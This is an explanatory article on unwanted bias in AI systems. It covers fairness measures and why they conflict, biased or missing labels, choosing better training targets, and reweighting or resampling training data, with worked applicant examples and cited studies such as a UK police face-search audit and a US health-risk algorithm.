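# Reducing Unwanted Bias in AI Through Training Data, Objectives and Model Design

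## What unwanted bias is and where training can change it

An AI system shows unwanted bias when it works worse for some groups of people than for others, or treats them differently, without a good reason. A model that reads X-rays may miss more disease in women than in men. A credit model may raise a bank's overall profit but turn down reliable borrowers from a minority because it was trained on old loan records that reflect discrimination. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) uses the credit example to show that a model can be accurate on average and still discriminate. Researchers call the characteristic that separates the groups, such as sex, race or age, a protected attribute. Developers can try to prevent bias during training, when the model learns its behaviour from data, or they can correct for it once the model is finished.

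Police face searches in the UK are a well-measured case of unwanted bias. Officers run about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test it commissioned. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, for instance from a doorbell camera, and the software returns the custody photographs that resemble it most, each with a similarity score. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test, in which the Laboratory searched for 401 volunteers in a database of about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of women and men and of Asian, Black and white people. In 3,914 of the searches, the database held no picture of the person, so any match was a mistake. At a similarity threshold of 0.8, the software returned a false match in 0.04% of these searches for white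 subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. The rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women.

Raising the threshold to 0.9 eliminated the false matches, but it also made the software miss people whose photographs were in the database, in 13% of searches for Black subjects, 9% for white subjects and 2% for Asian subjects. The size of the gap and the kind of error therefore depend on the threshold. Estimates for small groups are also imprecise, because the 9.9% comes from only 60 women and has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points. Ferrara warns that audits of small combined groups often report noise as bias, though the difference between Black women and Black men here is much too large to be noise.

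A false match may make someone in the database a suspect in a case they have nothing to do with. Trained officers are supposed to check every match by eye, and the Home Office has bought a new algorithm that it says can run at settings without significant differences between groups. Police forces had earlier lobbied successfully against a fix because it produced fewer potential suspects, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. In November 2026 the police inspectorate still found that the algorithm wrongly flags people from ethnic minorities more often, according to a Guardian report cited in Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

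The Laboratory did not establish why the software confuses Black women so often. The training photographs may have included too few of them, but nobody can tell from error rates alone. A gap this large doesn't seem to be inherent in the task. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition*, which concerns a different product, one for live video, the differences between groups were not statistically significant at two of the three thresholds.

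### How a model learns, and where a developer can step in

Most of the models at issue learn by supervised training. The developer collects examples, each pairing an input $x$ (a photograph, an X-ray, a job application) with a label $y$, the answer the model should give. The model is a function $f_\theta$ with adjustable numbers $\theta$, often millions of them. Training repeats three steps. The model makes predictions for some examples, a formula called the loss turns each prediction and its label into a number that is larger for worse predictions, and the training program adjusts $\theta$ slightly to reduce the loss. A common loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct label. This loss is 0.11 at $p = 0.9$ and 2.30 at $p = 0.1$.

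Standard training looks for the $\theta$ with the lowest average loss $\ell$ over all $n$ examples:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Papers call this empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. Groups appear nowhere in the formula, and that has consequences when one group is larger. Take an invented set of 1,000 job applicants. Group A has 700 of them, of whom 420 (60%) are truly qualified. Group B has 300, of whom 90 (30%) are. (The share of a group for whom the outcome is true is the group's base rate; doctors call it prevalence.) If $L_A$ and $L_B$ are the average losses within the groups, standard training minimises

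$$0.7\,L_A + 0.3\,L_B,$$

so cutting group A's loss by 0.03 does as much for the total as cutting group B's by 0.07. Where a model cannot fit both groups equally well, it will tend to fit group A.

Developers can change every part of the formula. They can redefine the target $y$, for example from "got hired last time" to "performed well in the job". They can add new examples to the data or reweight the old ones. Even with the same target and data, they can change the objective, for instance by penalising a difference between the groups or by minimising the larger of $L_A$ and $L_B$ instead of their weighted average. They can also choose a model $f_\theta$ with a different internal structure or different prior training. Alternatively, they can leave the trained model alone and adjust its decisions afterwards, for example with a different threshold.

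### Measuring the difference

Before changing anything, a developer has to specify which difference between groups matters. The protected attribute $A$ has the value $a$ for group A and $b$ for group B. The true label $Y$ is 1 for qualified and 0 for not qualified. The model's score $R$ is its estimate of the probability that $Y = 1$. The decision $\hat Y$ is based on that score and is 1 for approval.

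Demographic parity asks that every group receive positive decisions at the same rate, whatever the truth about its members:

$$P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = a) = P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = b)$$

Equalized odds makes the comparison separately among the qualified and among the unqualified:

$$P(\hat Y = 1 \mid Y = y, A = a) = P(\hat Y = 1 \mid Y = y, A = b) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1$$

For $y = 1$, this is the true positive rate, the share of qualified people whom the model approves; for $y = 0$, it is the false positive rate. Equal opportunity is a weaker condition that requires only one of these rates, usually the true positive rate, to match across groups.

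Calibration by group concerns what a score means. Among people with a score of $r$, a share $r$ should have the outcome, in each group $g$:

$$P(Y = 1 \mid R = r, A = g) = r$$

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, also use a looser version of calibration called sufficiency, under which a given score must correspond to the same outcome rate in every group, even if the score differs from that rate.

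Worst-group accuracy, finally, is the accuracy on whichever group comes out lowest:

$$\min_{g} \; P(\hat Y = Y \mid A = g)$$

A developer can raise it without making the groups equal. A fairness gap is the difference between groups in any of these quantities, so the term is nearly meaningless unless the writer says which quantity is meant.

Suppose a simple classifier scores the 1,000 applicants. It gives strong applications 0.7 and approves them, and gives weak ones 0.2 and rejects them.

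| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 700 | 300 |
| Truly qualified | 420 (60%) | 90 (30%) |
| Approved (score 0.7) | 560, of whom 392 qualified | 60, of whom 42 qualified |
| Rejected (score 0.2) | 140, of whom 28 qualified | 240, of whom 48 qualified |
| Positive rate | 560/700 = 80% | 60/300 = 20% |
| True positive rate | 392/420 = 93.3% | 42/90 = 46.7% |
| False positive rate | 168/280 = 60% | 18/210 = 8.6% |
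| Share qualified at score 0.7 | 70% | 70% |
| Share qualified at score 0.2 | 20% | 20% |
| Accuracy | 504/700 = 72% | 234/300 = 78% |

The classifier is perfectly calibrated in both groups, so a manager can interpret a score of 0.7 the same way for any applicant. But a qualified member of group B is about half as likely to be approved as a qualified member of group A, and the groups' positive rates differ by 60 points. Worst-group accuracy is 72%, and the worst group is A, because the classifier approves 168 unqualified members of that group. A developer who tracked only worst-group accuracy would therefore try to help group A.

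### Why the measures conflict

It would be natural to ask for a classifier that passes every test. When base rates differ, there generally isn't one, and a little algebra is enough to see why. Let a group have base rate $\pi$, and suppose that both groups have the same true positive rate $t$ and the same false positive rate $f$, as equalized odds demands. The group's positive rate is then

$$t\pi + f(1-\pi) = f + \pi(t - f).$$

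With base rates of 0.6 and 0.3, the positive rates differ by $0.3\,(t-f)$. The difference is zero only if $t = f$, meaning the classifier approves qualified and unqualified people equally often and so is useless for telling them apart.

Equalized odds collides with calibration as well. Among those whom the classifier approves, the qualified share is

$$\frac{t\pi}{t\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

With $t = 0.8$ and $f = 0.2$ for both groups, the classifier approves 392 members of group A, of whom 336 (86%) are qualified, and 114 members of group B, of whom 72 (63%) are qualified. An approved applicant is therefore more likely to be qualified in group A than in group B. Leaving aside degenerate cases, the qualified share of approved applicants is the same in both groups only if $f = 0$, and the corresponding share for rejected applicants is the same only if $t = 1$, so meeting both conditions requires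 a classifier that makes no mistakes.

Demographic parity and calibration are in tension because calibrated scores must average to each group's base rate. Here those rates are 0.60 in group A and 0.30 in group B, so the scores cannot have the same distribution in both groups. A developer could still equalise approval rates by setting a separate cut-off for each group, but applicants with identical scores would then be treated differently. A classifier that made no errors would approve 60% of group A and 30% of group B, so equalising those rates would reduce its accuracy.

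Pfohl and colleagues conclude that when the data faithfully represent a population in which groups differ, the best possible predictor for each group will usually have unequal error rates. An audit that finds unequal error rates therefore doesn't prove that anything went wrong in training. Their argument covers uses in which the goal is accurate prediction for everybody, and they say explicitly that an accurate model can still do harm through the policy around it. They also show that the measure a good model will satisfy depends on how the groups differ. Suppose only the base rates differ, so that qualified people look alike on paper in both groups, as do unqualified people. Then a model that does not see group membership satisfies equalized odds but in general fails calibration by group. The best possible model that does see group membership is calibrated by group but in general fails equalized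 odds.

### Where the difference comes from

A dataset can differ between groups in more than its base rates. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, sort the possibilities by cause. Their setting is medical imaging. A patient has some underlying disease $D$, which nobody observes directly, and a label $Y$, which is somebody's record of it. The image contains features that the disease causes, $X_D$, and features that come from the patient's group, $X_A$. In a photograph of a skin lesion, $X_D$ would be the lesion and $X_A$ the colour of the surrounding skin. They define a dataset as unbiased if the group features add nothing once the disease features are known:

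$$P(Y \mid X_D) = P(Y \mid X_D, X_A)$$

If that fails, a model can lower its training loss by using information about the patient's group, and standard training will push it to do so. Even a model that fitted the data perfectly would reproduce this kind of bias.

The condition can fail because the disease is more common in one group, $P(D \mid a) \neq P(D \mid b)$. In a chest X-ray collection, for example, a larger share of the men than of the women might be sick. Sometimes such a difference is real and useful. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Alzheimer's disease, for which age is a recognised risk factor. A model that predicts patients' outcomes from brain scans should use age, and removing it would make the predictions worse. The paper contrasts this with skin photographs from dermatology clinics. If patients of some racial groups have trouble getting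 an appointment, the collection will show the wrong prevalence for those groups, and a model trained on it will overdiagnose or underdiagnose disease in a clinic that everyone can reach.

The disease may also look different in the two groups, $P(X_D \mid D, a) \neq P(X_D \mid D, b)$. If doctors tend to diagnose women later, the same lung disease will appear more advanced on women's X-rays. *No Fair Lunch* gives the legitimate example of breast cancer, which looks different in men and women because breast density differs. An unfair difference arises when regions follow different rules about when to refer a patient for ultrasound. Patients are then scanned at different stages of the disease, and the model also learns quirks of each region's equipment. Jones and colleagues doubt that any training method can reliably repair an unfair difference in presentation, so better data may be the only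 general remedy.

The remaining source is the labelling, $P(Y \mid D, a) \neq P(Y \mid D, b)$, where people with the same condition get different labels. Hospitals may use different criteria. Doctors who diagnose osteoporosis reasonably consider a patient's age, so two similar scans can rightly lead to different diagnoses. The difference is unwanted when a language model generates the labels from radiologists' written reports and is less accurate in Spanish than in English. Patients whose doctors write in Spanish then get worse labels, and the errors enter the training data as if they were correct lung findings.

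Bad labels do more harm when the model can recognise the group they affect. In *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, Jones and Glocker (2025) studied eleven combinations of a medical image collection and a protected attribute. In each, they relabelled a random 25% of one group's sick patients as healthy. They trained ten models on the corrupted labels and ten on the originals, then tested them on clean data. They also measured how well a separate classifier could identify the group from the image, using the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The AUC ranged from 0.64 for sex in photographs of the retina to 0.99 for sex in chest X-rays. Below 0.9, the bad labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy. The model could not tell the groups apart well, so one group's correct labels largely made up for the other's wrong ones. Where the group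 was easy to identify, accuracy fell, mostly for the mislabelled group.

In each pair of examples in *No Fair Lunch*, the fair and unfair cases arise in different ways, but nobody can tell them apart from the data alone. Someone has to know how the clinic worked and decide whether the model should use the resulting difference. Calling a bias "unwanted" is therefore a judgement about a use, which can't be made from the dataset alone. Similarly, the same applicant counts, with a base rate of 60% against 30%, might reflect real differences in training or an advertisement that reached few strong candidates in group B. In a real dataset, they might also reflect recruiters who marked group B down.

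Jones and colleagues suggest a rough test, which is to imagine an unbiased setting in which the model will work and ask whether the difference would still exist there. If it would not, it is probably unfair. The test works well for differences caused by a labelling policy that a hospital has since dropped, but less well for those caused by poor access to care, which may persist wherever the model is used. This is presumably why they allow the imagined setting to be hypothetical. They call the test simplistic and expect that a medical ethicist will often have to help. The answer also affects which fairness measure to choose. If every difference in the data is legitimate, measures such as equal opportunity, which rely on the labels as given, make sense. If some differences are unfair, agreement with the labels is a poor goal, and a measure like demographic parity may be more appropriate.

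### Three aims that papers mix up

Researchers studying "fairness" pursue at least three different goals, and Jones and colleagues argue that much of the confusion in the field arises when researchers don't say which one they mean.

One aim is to equalise rates between groups. The developer picks a measure such as demographic parity or equalized odds and tries to close the gap, and may give up some of the model's performance to do so. This permits some odd solutions. In the applicant example, a developer could equalise the true positive rates by rejecting qualified members of group A until their rate also fell to 46.7%. That would take approval away from 196 qualified people without approving anyone else in group B. Researchers call this levelling down. In medical diagnosis, it would mean deliberately missing disease.

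Another aim is to achieve the best possible performance for every group on in-distribution data, meaning data like the training data. Researchers usually obtain it by randomly splitting one collection into a training part and a test part. Worst-group accuracy is a natural measure for this aim, which does not value equality for its own sake. However, the test part has the same flaws as the training part. Suppose the firm's records mark only 60 of group B's 90 qualified applicants as qualified. A model that reproduced the records exactly would score 100% on the test part while rejecting a third of the qualified applicants in group B.

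The third aim is to train on biased data and perform well on unbiased data. Any difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on is called a distribution shift, and data from after the shift are called out-of-distribution. On this view, a fair model is one that handles a particular shift, from the world as recorded to a world without the unfair part, so low accuracy on the original records may be a good sign.

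A method that suits one aim can fail at another. For example, removing group information from a model's internal representation began as a way to get demographic parity, and researchers have since tried it for the other two aims with mixed results. When the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, removing information that standard training would use provably also removes something relevant to the prediction. A developer who reads that a method "improves fairness" therefore needs to know which measure improved and on what test data.

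The third aim is hard to test well because this requires a biased training set and an unbiased test set for the same task. Jones and colleagues point out that anyone who had the unbiased data could simply train on them. Researchers therefore build artificial datasets or damage real ones. Jones and colleagues delete half of one group's sick patients, blur half of their images, or flip half of their labels, and then test on the undamaged version. The experiment is well controlled because they know exactly what they changed. But real bias probably comes from several sources at once, and it is also present in the "undamaged" data.

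## Choosing what the model is trained to predict

A model learns to predict the recorded label $\tilde Y$ in its training data, which often stands in for an outcome $Y$ that the developer cares about but can't easily measure. Given enough data, standard training produces an estimate of $P(\tilde Y = 1 \mid X)$, where $X$ is the input. If $P(\tilde Y = 1 \mid X)$ differs from $P(Y = 1 \mid X)$ for one group, the usual remedies don't help by themselves. Giving a group's examples more weight makes the model fit that group's recorded labels more closely, including the wrong ones. A constraint such as equal opportunity compares true positive rates across groups, but those rates are calculated from the same recorded labels.

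### Predicting costs instead of needs

The founding case is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management", a programme that gives people with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had access to the algorithm's inputs, scores and training target, as well as the patients' later medical records. Outside researchers rarely get this access. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, excluding race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores above the 97th percentile and asked doctors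 to consider those above the 55th.

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

An audit that compared the algorithm's scores with the costs it was trained to predict would have found almost no racial bias. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 and white patients $34,059, so the scores were roughly calibrated by group for cost. But Black patients cost about $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost underestimates their needs. Everyone in the study had insurance, so the researchers point to other barriers to explain the gap, such as transport, time off work, distrust of the health system and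 the way doctors treat Black patients.

The researchers then trained three new models on two thirds of the data, again without race, and changed only the target. They tested them on the remaining third, looking at the 3% of patients with the highest scores:

| Training target | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
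| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training on the health target nearly doubled the Black share of the top group. The resulting model was worse at finding expensive patients, which matters if the aim is to save money, though the evidence is that these programmes mostly prevent medical crises and don't lower overall costs. The paper's abstract gives a larger rise in the Black share, from 17.7% to 46.5%. That figure comes from a simulation rather than a retrained model. The researchers swapped healthier white patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy.

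The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When it changed the target to an index combining health and cost, and kept the same inputs and training process, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. Doctors' judgement had corrected much less. Black patients made up 19.2% of the patients the hospital enrolled, and would have made up 26.9% if it had chosen those with the worst predicted health at each score level.

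Cost was an understandable choice because many datasets include it and nobody has to clean it, as Obermeyer explained in Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. The replacement is also a proxy, since a chronic condition enters the records only after a doctor has diagnosed it.

### A biased model that passes its own tests

The hospital's cost records were correct but measured the wrong thing. Labels can also be inaccurate when the people who assign them apply different standards to different groups. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* notes that diagnoses in clinical records may reflect a doctor's judgement and circumstances more than standard criteria.

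In the earlier example of 1,000 job applicants, the records mark only 60 of group B's 90 qualified applicants as qualified. Suppose recruiters marked down the other 30 because of career breaks. A model trained on these records approves 90% of the applicants marked as qualified and 10% of everyone else, including 3 of the 30.

| | Group A | Group B, by the firm's records | Group B, in truth |
|---|---|---|---|
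| Qualified | 420 | 60 | 90 |
| Qualified and approved | 378 | 54 | 57 |
| Unqualified and approved | 28 | 24 | 21 |
| True positive rate | 90% | 90% | 63.3% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% | 82% |

According to the records, the model is equally accurate for both groups and satisfies equalized odds exactly, so adding a penalty for violating equalized odds would change nothing. But the model actually rejects 37% of the qualified people in group B and 10% of those in group A.

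Demographic parity doesn't use labels, so it would at least detect the gap between the model's approval rates, 58% for group A and 26% for group B. But a developer who closed that gap still wouldn't know which rejected members of group B to approve, because the model scores the mislabelled 30 like people who really are unqualified. In a simulated lending example in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), demographic parity removed every gap measured against the true outcome, but only because the simulated error was a simple linear shift. The other constraints failed because they relied on the biased label.

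The recruiters' errors could do damage even if they were random within group B. In the original example, 42 of that group's 60 strong applications came from qualified people, so the model scored them 0.7. If recruiters mislabel a random third of the qualified people, only 28 of the 60 have a positive label and the score drops to 0.47. A model that uses group membership and approves applications scoring at least 0.5 would then reject everyone in group B. A model that couldn't tell the groups apart would pool all 620 strong applications, 420 of them with positive labels, so it would score them 0.68 and still approve them. In Jones and Glocker's medical experiments, the effect of mislabelling also depended on whether the model could recognise the group.

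Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, found the same effect in other kinds of data. They changed some of the disadvantaged group's positive training labels to negative, left the test labels unchanged, and trained each model ten times. Changing 20% of the labels widened the gap in true positive rates between men and women from 0.08 to 0.21 in an income dataset and from 0.01 to 0.09 in chest X-rays. In both datasets, a separate classifier could identify a person's sex with an AUC above 0.9. In two datasets where the AUC for identifying race was below 0.7, the gap didn't change significantly even when they changed all of the disadvantaged group's positive labels. The unchanged test labels may have biases of their own, though.

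### Whether fairness costs accuracy

Papers on fairness methods commonly report a trade-off in which fairer models are less accurate. Wrong labels can make this trade-off appear even when the fairer model is more accurate. Suppose the firm changed its model to approve the 27 mislabelled applicants it now rejects. True accuracy in group B would rise from 82% to 91%, but accuracy measured against the records would fall from 90% to 81%. A researcher who had only the records would conclude that narrowing the gap in approval rates had reduced accuracy by nine points.

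Testing this on real people requires two labels for each person. In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) used a dataset of 856 school pupils that includes both a human guess about how each pupil would do and how the pupil actually did. They trained models on the guesses, using a range of fairness methods at different strengths, and averaged the results over five random splits of the data. Fairer models were less accurate when scored against the guesses, as usual, but more accurate when scored against the actual outcomes. The methods with the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the guesses tended to do worse on the outcomes, so a benchmark that has only biased labels may rank methods in the wrong order.

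The experiment used one small dataset, and the pupils' actual results probably reflect some unfairness too. Defrance and colleagues say that such dual-label datasets are rare and often small. The trade-off also remains where the labels are correct and base rates really differ. But a loss of accuracy on biased labels is weak evidence that a fairness method made the predictions worse.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

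Sometimes a label is missing because of an earlier decision. A bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, and a court never learns what a detained defendant would have done on bail. Researchers call this problem selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites findings that testing a credit model on approved borrowers systematically misrepresents its accuracy and fairness across all applicants.

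The original classifier for the 1,000 applicants shows how far off such a test can be. Suppose the firm hires the 620 people whom the classifier approves and later records who was qualified. In both groups, 70% of those hired were qualified, so the groups look identical. The classifier also appears to have missed no qualified applicants, because the firm has no outcomes for the 28 it rejected in group A and the 48 in group B. Without further assumptions, the firm can only conclude that group B's base rate, which is actually 30%, lies between 14% (if none of the 240 rejected were qualified) and 94% (if all of them were).

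Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, examine what an auditor can establish when some outcomes are missing. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by the difference in approval rates. For some existing algorithms, the observed data are enough to show that a better compromise between the two exists, whatever the missing outcomes are. The auditor can then construct a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair under all possible missing outcomes. To determine the whole trade-off, the auditor must make a stronger assumption, that among people with the same recorded characteristics, those with observed outcomes are no different from the rest. This assumption would fail if a loan officer had relied on an unrecorded impression from an interview. The method has not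 yet been applied to real cases.

Medical datasets often label untested patients as healthy, which hides the problem. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, matched Black and white emergency patients at two US hospitals on age, sex, main complaint and urgency. At the Boston hospital, doctors ordered blood cultures, which detect serious infections, for 10.3% of white and 9.5% of Black patients. They ordered tests for troponin, a marker of heart damage, for 17.2% of white and 19.3% of Black patients. Models trained on such labels might therefore underestimate the risk of infection in Black patients and of heart damage in white patients. The differences are small, and nobody can measure their effect on a model without knowing what the untested patients had.

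A developer could train only on tested patients, but these may be few and unlike the others. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, keep everyone and estimate the missing labels. They first train a risk model $f(x)$ on the tested patients and a second model that estimates $\hat t$, the probability that a doctor would test a given patient. Then they alternate two steps. Each tested patient keeps the recorded label $\tilde y$, while each untested patient gets the current estimate $f(x)$ as a provisional label. Calling the result $q$, they retrain the risk model to minimise the sum over patients of

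$$\ell\big(f(x),\, q\big) + q\,\ell\big(\hat t\, f(x),\, \tilde y\big).$$

The first term fits the provisional labels. For an untested patient, the second term lowers the risk estimate, especially if doctors usually test similar patients. Untested patients from rarely tested groups therefore keep higher estimates. In simulations and on a partly simulated sepsis task built from hospital records, the method narrowed the performance gap between groups without reducing overall AUC. It assumes that, given the other inputs, group membership affects who gets tested but not who is ill. It also learns nothing about patients whom doctors never test.

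### When the better outcome is not on record

Changing the target requires data on a better outcome. Developers of the health algorithm could have used such data, because the hospital had the diagnoses all along. In criminal justice, developers mostly lack it, since courts have records of arrests but not of offences.

A developer may still be able to measure the better outcome for a few people. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, suggest using a sample that is too small for training to check a model trained on the proxy. In the example with the mislabelled 30, the model rejects 222 members of group B. The records list only 6 of them (3%) as qualified, but 33 (15%) actually are. If the firm gave 100 of these people a work trial, it would expect about 15 to pass rather than the 3 the records imply, which is enough to expose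 the problem. This check works only if the trial is fairer than the recruiters were.

If even a sample is out of reach, leaving out some of the inputs can help. Let $R_X$ be the best prediction of the recorded label $\tilde Y$ from inputs $X$, and $R_{X,W}$ the best prediction when the model also has an input $W$. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that adding $W$ changes the mean squared error on the true outcome $Y$ by

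$$E\big[\mathrm{Var}(\tilde Y \mid X)\big] - E\big[\mathrm{Var}(\tilde Y \mid X, W)\big] - 2\,E\big[\mathrm{Cov}(R_{X,W},\, Y \mid X)\big].$$

The first two terms together are the improvement in predicting the recorded label, which is never negative. So if the covariance is zero or negative, any $W$ that changes the predictions makes them worse predictions of the true outcome. For example, if two people have the same number of past arrests but one lives in a more heavily policed neighbourhood, that person has probably committed fewer offences. Yet a model that predicts arrests will give them the higher score if it knows the neighbourhood.

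They also tried this on the synthetic version of the health data that Obermeyer's team released. Both models predicted cost, but one did not use past costs or demographic information. At every programme size, that model identified more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic conditions, and it selected more Black patients. This is a simple fix when a better target is unavailable, but it requires knowing which inputs to drop.

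Statistical checks on the biased data are less useful. Ceccon and colleagues propose comparing how well a classifier separates recorded positives from recorded negatives in each group, on the theory that wrong labels make the two harder to separate. This can detect haphazard errors, but it would miss the bias of recruiters who consistently marked down career breaks, because a classifier can learn a consistent prejudice and still separate the recorded labels well. Pfohl and colleagues note that finding such errors requires knowing how the bias arose.

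A developer can make such knowledge explicit. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) provides a programming language for stating assumptions about labelling, for instance that the labels are always correct for the advantaged group. But the best model can depend on which assumptions the developer makes. When Zanger-Tishler and colleagues simulated true offending for 25,918 real felony arrests, adding the neighbourhood as an input improved the predictions under some plausible assumptions about where people offend and worsened them under others.

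## Reweighting and rebalancing the examples already held

A developer who has chosen a target can change how much each example counts in training without collecting new data. Among the 1,000 job applicants, 60% of group A and 30% of group B are qualified, so a model can lower its training loss by treating group membership as a sign of qualification. Reweighting the examples can remove that link from the data, but the model's decisions may stay the same.

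### Breaking the link between group and label

The usual weights come from Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, who call the method reweighing. An example from group $a$ with label $y$ gets the weight

$$w(a,y) = \frac{P(A=a)\,P(Y=y)}{P(A=a,\,Y=y)}.$$

The numerator is the share of the data that this combination of group and label would make up if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is its actual share. Group A makes up 70% of applicants, and 51% of all applicants are qualified, so 35.7% would be qualified members of group A if group and label were unrelated. The actual share is 42%, so each of these people gets a weight of 0.357/0.42 = 0.85.

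| | Applicants | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, qualified | 420 | 0.85 | 357 |
| Group A, unqualified | 280 | 1.225 | 343 |
| Group B, qualified | 90 | 1.7 | 153 |
| Group B, unqualified | 210 | 0.7 | 147 |

Both groups now have a weighted positive rate of 51%, while group A keeps 70% of the total weight. Training then minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(a_i, y_i)\;\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big).$$

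The weights use group membership only during training, so the finished model doesn't need it as an input.

According to the documentation of AIF360, a software toolkit for fairness, reweighing is meant "to ensure fairness before classification". This is accurate if "before" is taken literally, because the formula guarantees only that group and label are unrelated in the weighted data, not that the predictions will be fair. Kamiran and Calders write only that a model trained on such data is "likely" to discriminate less.

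The applicant example shows how little may change. Suppose the model sees an applicant's group and whether the application is strong or weak, and gives each combination its weighted share of qualified people as a score:

| | Share truly qualified | Score after reweighing |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, strong | 70% | 0.62 |
| Group A, weak | 20% | 0.15 |
| Group B, strong | 70% | 0.85 |
| Group B, weak | 20% | 0.38 |

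With a cut-off of 0.5, the firm still approves every strong application and rejects every weak one, so the approval rates stay at 80% and 20%. A model that doesn't see the group would score strong applications 0.65 and weak ones 0.28, so it would make the same decisions. The weights change how common each combination of group and label is, but not the share of people in each combination who have strong applications. Among qualified people, that share is still 93% in group A and only 47% in group B.

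The average gap between the groups' scores falls from 0.30 to 0.05, but the scores are no longer calibrated, since a score of 0.85 in group B now means a 70% chance of being qualified. Decisions can also change abruptly. At a cut-off of 0.35, the firm would approve everyone in group B and 80% of group A.

Kamiran and Calders had more success on real data, in an experiment that predicted which of 48,842 people in a US census dataset earned more than $50,000 a year. They measured the gap between the shares of men and women predicted to earn that much. Removing sex from the inputs didn't help, because other inputs reveal it. A decision tree had a gap of 16.5 percentage points with sex and 16.7 without. They resampled the training data with "preferential" sampling, which copies or removes the examples closest to the decision boundary. This cut the tree's gap to 3.3 points and lowered its accuracy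 from 86.1% to 84.3%. Plain reweighing generally gave a worse compromise between accuracy and the gap.

They also tried changing labels, a method called "massaging". In the applicant data, marking 63 unqualified members of group B as qualified and 63 qualified members of group A as unqualified would give the same 51% in both groups. This might be defensible if recruiters had mislabelled people near the boundary, but it would add 126 errors if the labels were right.

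### Weighting, copying and discarding

Some training programs can't use weights, so Kamiran and Calders offer sampling as a substitute. The developer draws 357, 343, 153 and 147 examples from the four combinations, taking some people twice and leaving others out. Many later papers make all four combinations the same size, which is what "balanced" usually means in work on shortcuts. Oversampling would copy people until each combination had 420 rows, so each qualified member of group B would appear 4.7 times on average. Undersampling would keep 90 people from each combination and discard 640 of the 1,000. Equalising only the group sizes, with 300 people from each group, would leave the base rates at 60% and 30%.

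Copies contain no new information, so a flexible model can memorise the 90 qualified members of group B, including their irrelevant details, without getting better at recognising new ones. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) give an extreme case in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*. They made 9,000 pictures of land birds and waterbirds on land or water backgrounds, with 28 pictures of the rarest combination of bird and background and 6,404 of the most common. Balancing the groups fully by oversampling meant using each of the 28 pictures about 229 times. Worst-group accuracy was then 0.366, compared with 0.376 without resampling.

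Undersampling avoids repeating examples, but fully balancing the groups would have kept only 112 of the 9,000 pictures. It is unclear how well undersampling worked because the published figures can't be right. The accuracy reported for the worst group (0.837) is higher than the average over all groups (0.777).

Weighting neither repeats nor discards examples, but it can fail in large networks. A weight multiplies an example's loss. If the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.999, the loss is about 0.001, and a weight of 1.7 raises it to about 0.0017. A network that can fit every training example will push all its losses towards zero whatever the weights are. Many different networks fit the training data perfectly, and the weights have little influence on which one training finds.

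The simple applicant model was different because its only input for the 60 members of group B with strong applications was "strong", so it had to give the 42 qualified and 18 unqualified people the same estimate. The weights raised that estimate from 0.70 to 0.85. A large network that read each person's full CV could learn all 60 labels separately.

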